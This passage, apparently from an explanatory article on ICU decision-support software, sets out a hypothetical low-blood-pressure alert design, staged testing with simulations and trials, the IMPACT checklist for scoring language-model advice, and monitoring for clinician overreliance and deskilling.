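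But more checking can delay treatment, as it did in Würzburg. Wolf and colleagues recommend showing possible diagnoses alongside actions that may help and do no harm, so that a team can act while still unsure. They also want displays that let experts recognise a familiar pattern at a glance, because real emergencies are less orderly than textbook diagnosis.

Designers can also make users decide before they see the advice, an approach that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied. In the alien puzzles, this reduced overreliance but did not clearly improve accuracy. It also took longer, so it suits only decisions that can wait. Clinicians in the trauma experiment rarely changed their first answers, so deciding first may replace some overreliance with underreliance.

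Finally, a display can save space by keeping details behind a link, and most staff who compared mock alerts at Emory wanted a link to the research. But people don't request information they don't know they need, and the fellows benefited from cues they had not asked for. The display should therefore show missing data and conflicting signs automatically, though background evidence can stay behind a link.

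### A design for falling blood pressure

Suppose Heather Thompson's blood pressure falls below the target her doctor has set. The following design is hypothetical.

The monitor sounds its usual alarm, which does not depend on AI. If Thompson seems close to collapse, the team treats her at once. Otherwise, after five minutes of low blood pressure, the software sends a short message to her nurse's bedside screen. It prompts the nurse to confirm the reading and Thompson's current drugs, and suggests quick checks, such as whether a drip has stopped. The software alerts Thompson's doctor when the nurse confirms, or after two minutes without an answer.

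The doctor and nurse see the same page. It shows the patient's blood pressure over the past few hours, her urine output, the fluid she has received and every drug the software has counted. It also lists liver failure as another possible cause of the low pressure, and includes a note that nobody has recorded how her pressure responds when someone raises her legs, with a suggestion to try it.

The doctor taps an initial plan (fluid, vasopressor, both or wait) or presses "urgent" to skip this step. The software then makes one recommendation: give 250 to 500 millilitres of fluid, recheck in 15 minutes, and start noradrenaline if blood pressure is still too low. Below it, the page shows how many similar patients the advice is based on, with a note that doctors treated them in different ways.

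Treatment changes only when the doctor orders it. The doctor can accept the fluid and postpone the noradrenaline, or dismiss the whole recommendation with one tap, without giving a reason. The software then gives no further prompts until the recheck is due or Thompson's condition changes. The nurse can see the doctor's decision and flag a concern.

If the blood pressure reading is out of date or nobody has confirmed the patient's drugs, the software shows which item is missing and doesn't recommend a dose. If it has data on too few similar patients, it displays a warning that explains this and states that it does not mean the patient is stable. If it loses its connection, the page shows that AI advice is off and displays the unit's usual protocol.

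| Design choice | Basis | Finding or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat first if collapse seems close | Teams with Cassandra acted later | Finding, from an operating-room simulation |
| Nurse confirms the data first | Fewer deaths in a ward programme where nurses reviewed alerts | Partly judgement, as the programme had other parts |
| Show what nobody has checked | Every team with Cassandra ordered the blood gas test | Finding, from the same simulation |
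| Doctor enters a plan first unless it is urgent | Less overreliance in the alien puzzles | Finding, but not from clinicians |
| One recommendation that depends on her response | Physicians did fairly well with one recommendation, and many preferred such plans | Suggestive finding, as the model tested could not produce them |
| Explain why there is no recommendation | Clinicians left out more needed treatments when AI withheld its prediction | Finding about the problem, judgement about the wording |
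| Nothing changes without an order | Ten of 11 Emory staff preferred this | Finding about preference, not safety |
| Limits of two, five and 15 minutes | None | Judgement |

The recommendation is the weakest part of this design. A model would have to learn what to do after each possible response, and four-hour blocks of old records are too coarse for that. Until a model can do this reliably, the hospital could leave out the recommendation and use the rest of the page.

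### Designing with staff

Many of these judgements depend on how a particular unit works, so its staff should help make them. REACT, a German project that started in October 2026, takes this approach. Doctors and medical informaticians at the Charité hospital in Berlin are working with AI specialists in Essen to decide what information intensivists need and what is technically possible, according to *Intensivmedizin* (2026) from idw, a German science news service. The project has 2.8 million euros in funding (idw, *Neue Datengrundlage für bessere Entscheidungen auf der Intensivstation*, 2026).

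The team plans two dashboards. One will compare planned antibiotic treatment with guidelines, which is close to what the American physicians wanted for routine decisions. The other will warn of circulatory instability and show what the warning is based on. This second dashboard will have to show staff something the bedside nurse has not already noticed.

Sivaraman and colleagues propose that designers first choose a decision that varies between doctors, then work out where reasoning goes wrong, and only then pick the information that might help. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) describes a project that begins similarly. Its pilot examines how ICU teams decide when to remove a breathing tube, instead of starting with a new prediction model.

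### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software analyses live data but staff see nothing | Late or missing data, errors in each patient group, alerts per shift, warning time before staff suspect a problem |
| Simulation | Teams treat simulated patients against the clock, with planted errors in the advice | Time to first treatment, errors caught, good advice rejected, change in each dose, who speaks up |
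| Small supervised use | A few clinicians use it for real patients under close supervision | Harm, near misses, delays, partial acceptance, reasons for refusal, workload |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who uses it and when | Deaths, time on organ support, harm, changes in treatment, workload, effects of repeated use |
| Monitoring | Staff use it routinely | Accuracy after updates, responses to alerts, partial acceptance, unaided skill, harm, cost |

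Silent running would show whether a model relies on doctors' own suspicions, as the early Epic model did. But if the software correctly predicts that a patient will collapse, and a nurse notices the danger and prevents it, the prediction will look like a false alarm. Clinicians therefore need to review a sample of apparent false alarms by hand.

### Scoring what a language model writes

A language model's advice is harder to score than a risk estimate because it can be accurate but vague, or sensible but too late. Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, offer a checklist for this. It has 21 items in six domains:

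- Integration: the answer combines clear goals, the patient's situation and the evidence.
- Mastery: the reasoning is sound and ethical, and admits uncertainty.
- Precision: the content is accurate, current, specific and unbiased.
- Applicability: staff could carry out the advice in this unit.
- Comprehensiveness: the answer covers the relevant organs, the benefits and harms, and the patient's wishes.
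- Timeliness: urgent actions come first, and the answer says when to reassess.

Advice to give Thompson fluid could be accurate but still lose marks for comprehensiveness if it left out her liver, and for timeliness if it did not include when to check her again.

A panel of 58 people from 12 countries and regions reviewed the draft, and 42 of them voted on it. An item stayed only if at least 30 voters rated it "necessary". All 42 chose that rating for accuracy of content, but only 29 did for next-step planning and 27 for alternative options. Yeh and colleagues dropped both items, partly because they overlapped with others, but a unit that treats patients like Thompson might want to put them back. The panel was also unbalanced, since 25 of the 42 voters were from Taiwan, only three of the 58 panelists were ICU nurses, and no patients took part.

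In a separate study, eight clinicians who used the framework to score AI-written ICU reports agreed well with one another (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). An automated evaluator, o3-mini, agreed with the clinicians even more closely (0.98). This shows that people and software can apply the framework consistently, but they could still all miss the same plausible error. Nobody has yet linked the scores to patient outcomes.

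The vote shows what clinicians consider important in an answer, but not what they would do after reading one. IMPACT therefore suits the silent stage best, where hospitals can use it to reject poor output before it reaches staff. They should not rely on the total score, because an answer could do well on 20 items and still contain a tenfold dosing error.

### Planted errors and the first patients

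The simulation should include both extreme doses and plausible errors, such as advice that overlooks a drug the patient is already receiving. The first error should come after a long run of sound advice, to test whether staff stop checking. Simulated time should keep passing while people read the screen. Wolf and colleagues recommend running full simulations early and watching what teams say and do. With interviews alone, they could easily have missed the delay they saw on video.

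Researchers also need to record partial acceptance, such as when a doctor gives the recommended fluid at once but waits an hour before starting the noradrenaline. For each treatment, they should record the doctor's plan before and after the advice, including the dose and time. Since asking for a plan can change the decision, some teams should see the advice without first being asked for one.

The next step is small-scale use under supervision. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022 for this early clinical stage, helps researchers describe such studies so that others can judge them. The supervision should include a senior clinician who checks each recommendation before anyone acts on it. This protects patients, but it may make users less careful because they know someone else is checking.

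This stage is mainly meant to find problems with the software and the workflow. It includes too few patients to establish safety. If the advice seriously harms none of 50 patients, the true rate of such harm could still be nearly 6%.

### A trial that allows for changing habits

Measuring an effect on deaths requires a much larger trial. If the software reduces the death rate from 30% to 27%, researchers need about 3,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomise whole units rather than individual patients.

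The effect may also change as staff get used to the software. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice had dealt with this. They propose measuring four effects. To illustrate these with invented figures, suppose doctors who have never used the software make 70 good decisions in every 100. Doctors using it for the first time make 78, those who have used it for three months make 74, and those who lose it after three months make 66.

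| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 74 − 78 = −4 |
| Global | Long use against no use | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Skilling | After losing it against never having it | 66 − 70 = −4 |

A trial that measured only the global effect would show a benefit of four decisions, but not that the benefit had halved or that doctors had become worse at deciding without the software. The fall from 78 to 74 could come from overreliance or from doctors ignoring correct advice. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Records of partial acceptance would also help, because doctors would move closer to wrong advice if they were relying on the software too much, and further from correct advice if they were ignoring it.

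Researchers can measure all four effects by having some doctors use the software throughout the trial, some never use it, some start at different times and some stop at different times. Switching the software on or off at random for each patient is simpler, but a doctor's experience with one patient can affect how they treat the next, which biases the comparison.

The method assumes that one doctor's use of the software does not affect another doctor's decisions, but ICU doctors share patients and discuss them every morning. Researchers could randomise whole units instead, but a trial with five periods would then have ten different schedules, so it would need at least ten units and preferably several times as many. The method also assumes that the software stays the same, so the developer would have to hold back updates or the researchers would have to treat each new version separately.

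### Monitoring after the trial

The results of a successful trial apply only to the software version and hospitals tested. A hospital should repeat part of the silent test after every update and name someone with the authority to switch the software off. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, a separate framework despite the similar name, adds cost, training and accountability to what should be monitored over the long term.

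If doctors refuse fewer recommendations over time, as the radiologists looking for lung clots did, the advice may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking it. The hospital can find out which by giving staff a few simulated cases each year in which the advice contains a known error. If staff catch fewer errors than they did before the software arrived on the unit, the refusal rate may be falling because they have stopped checking the advice.
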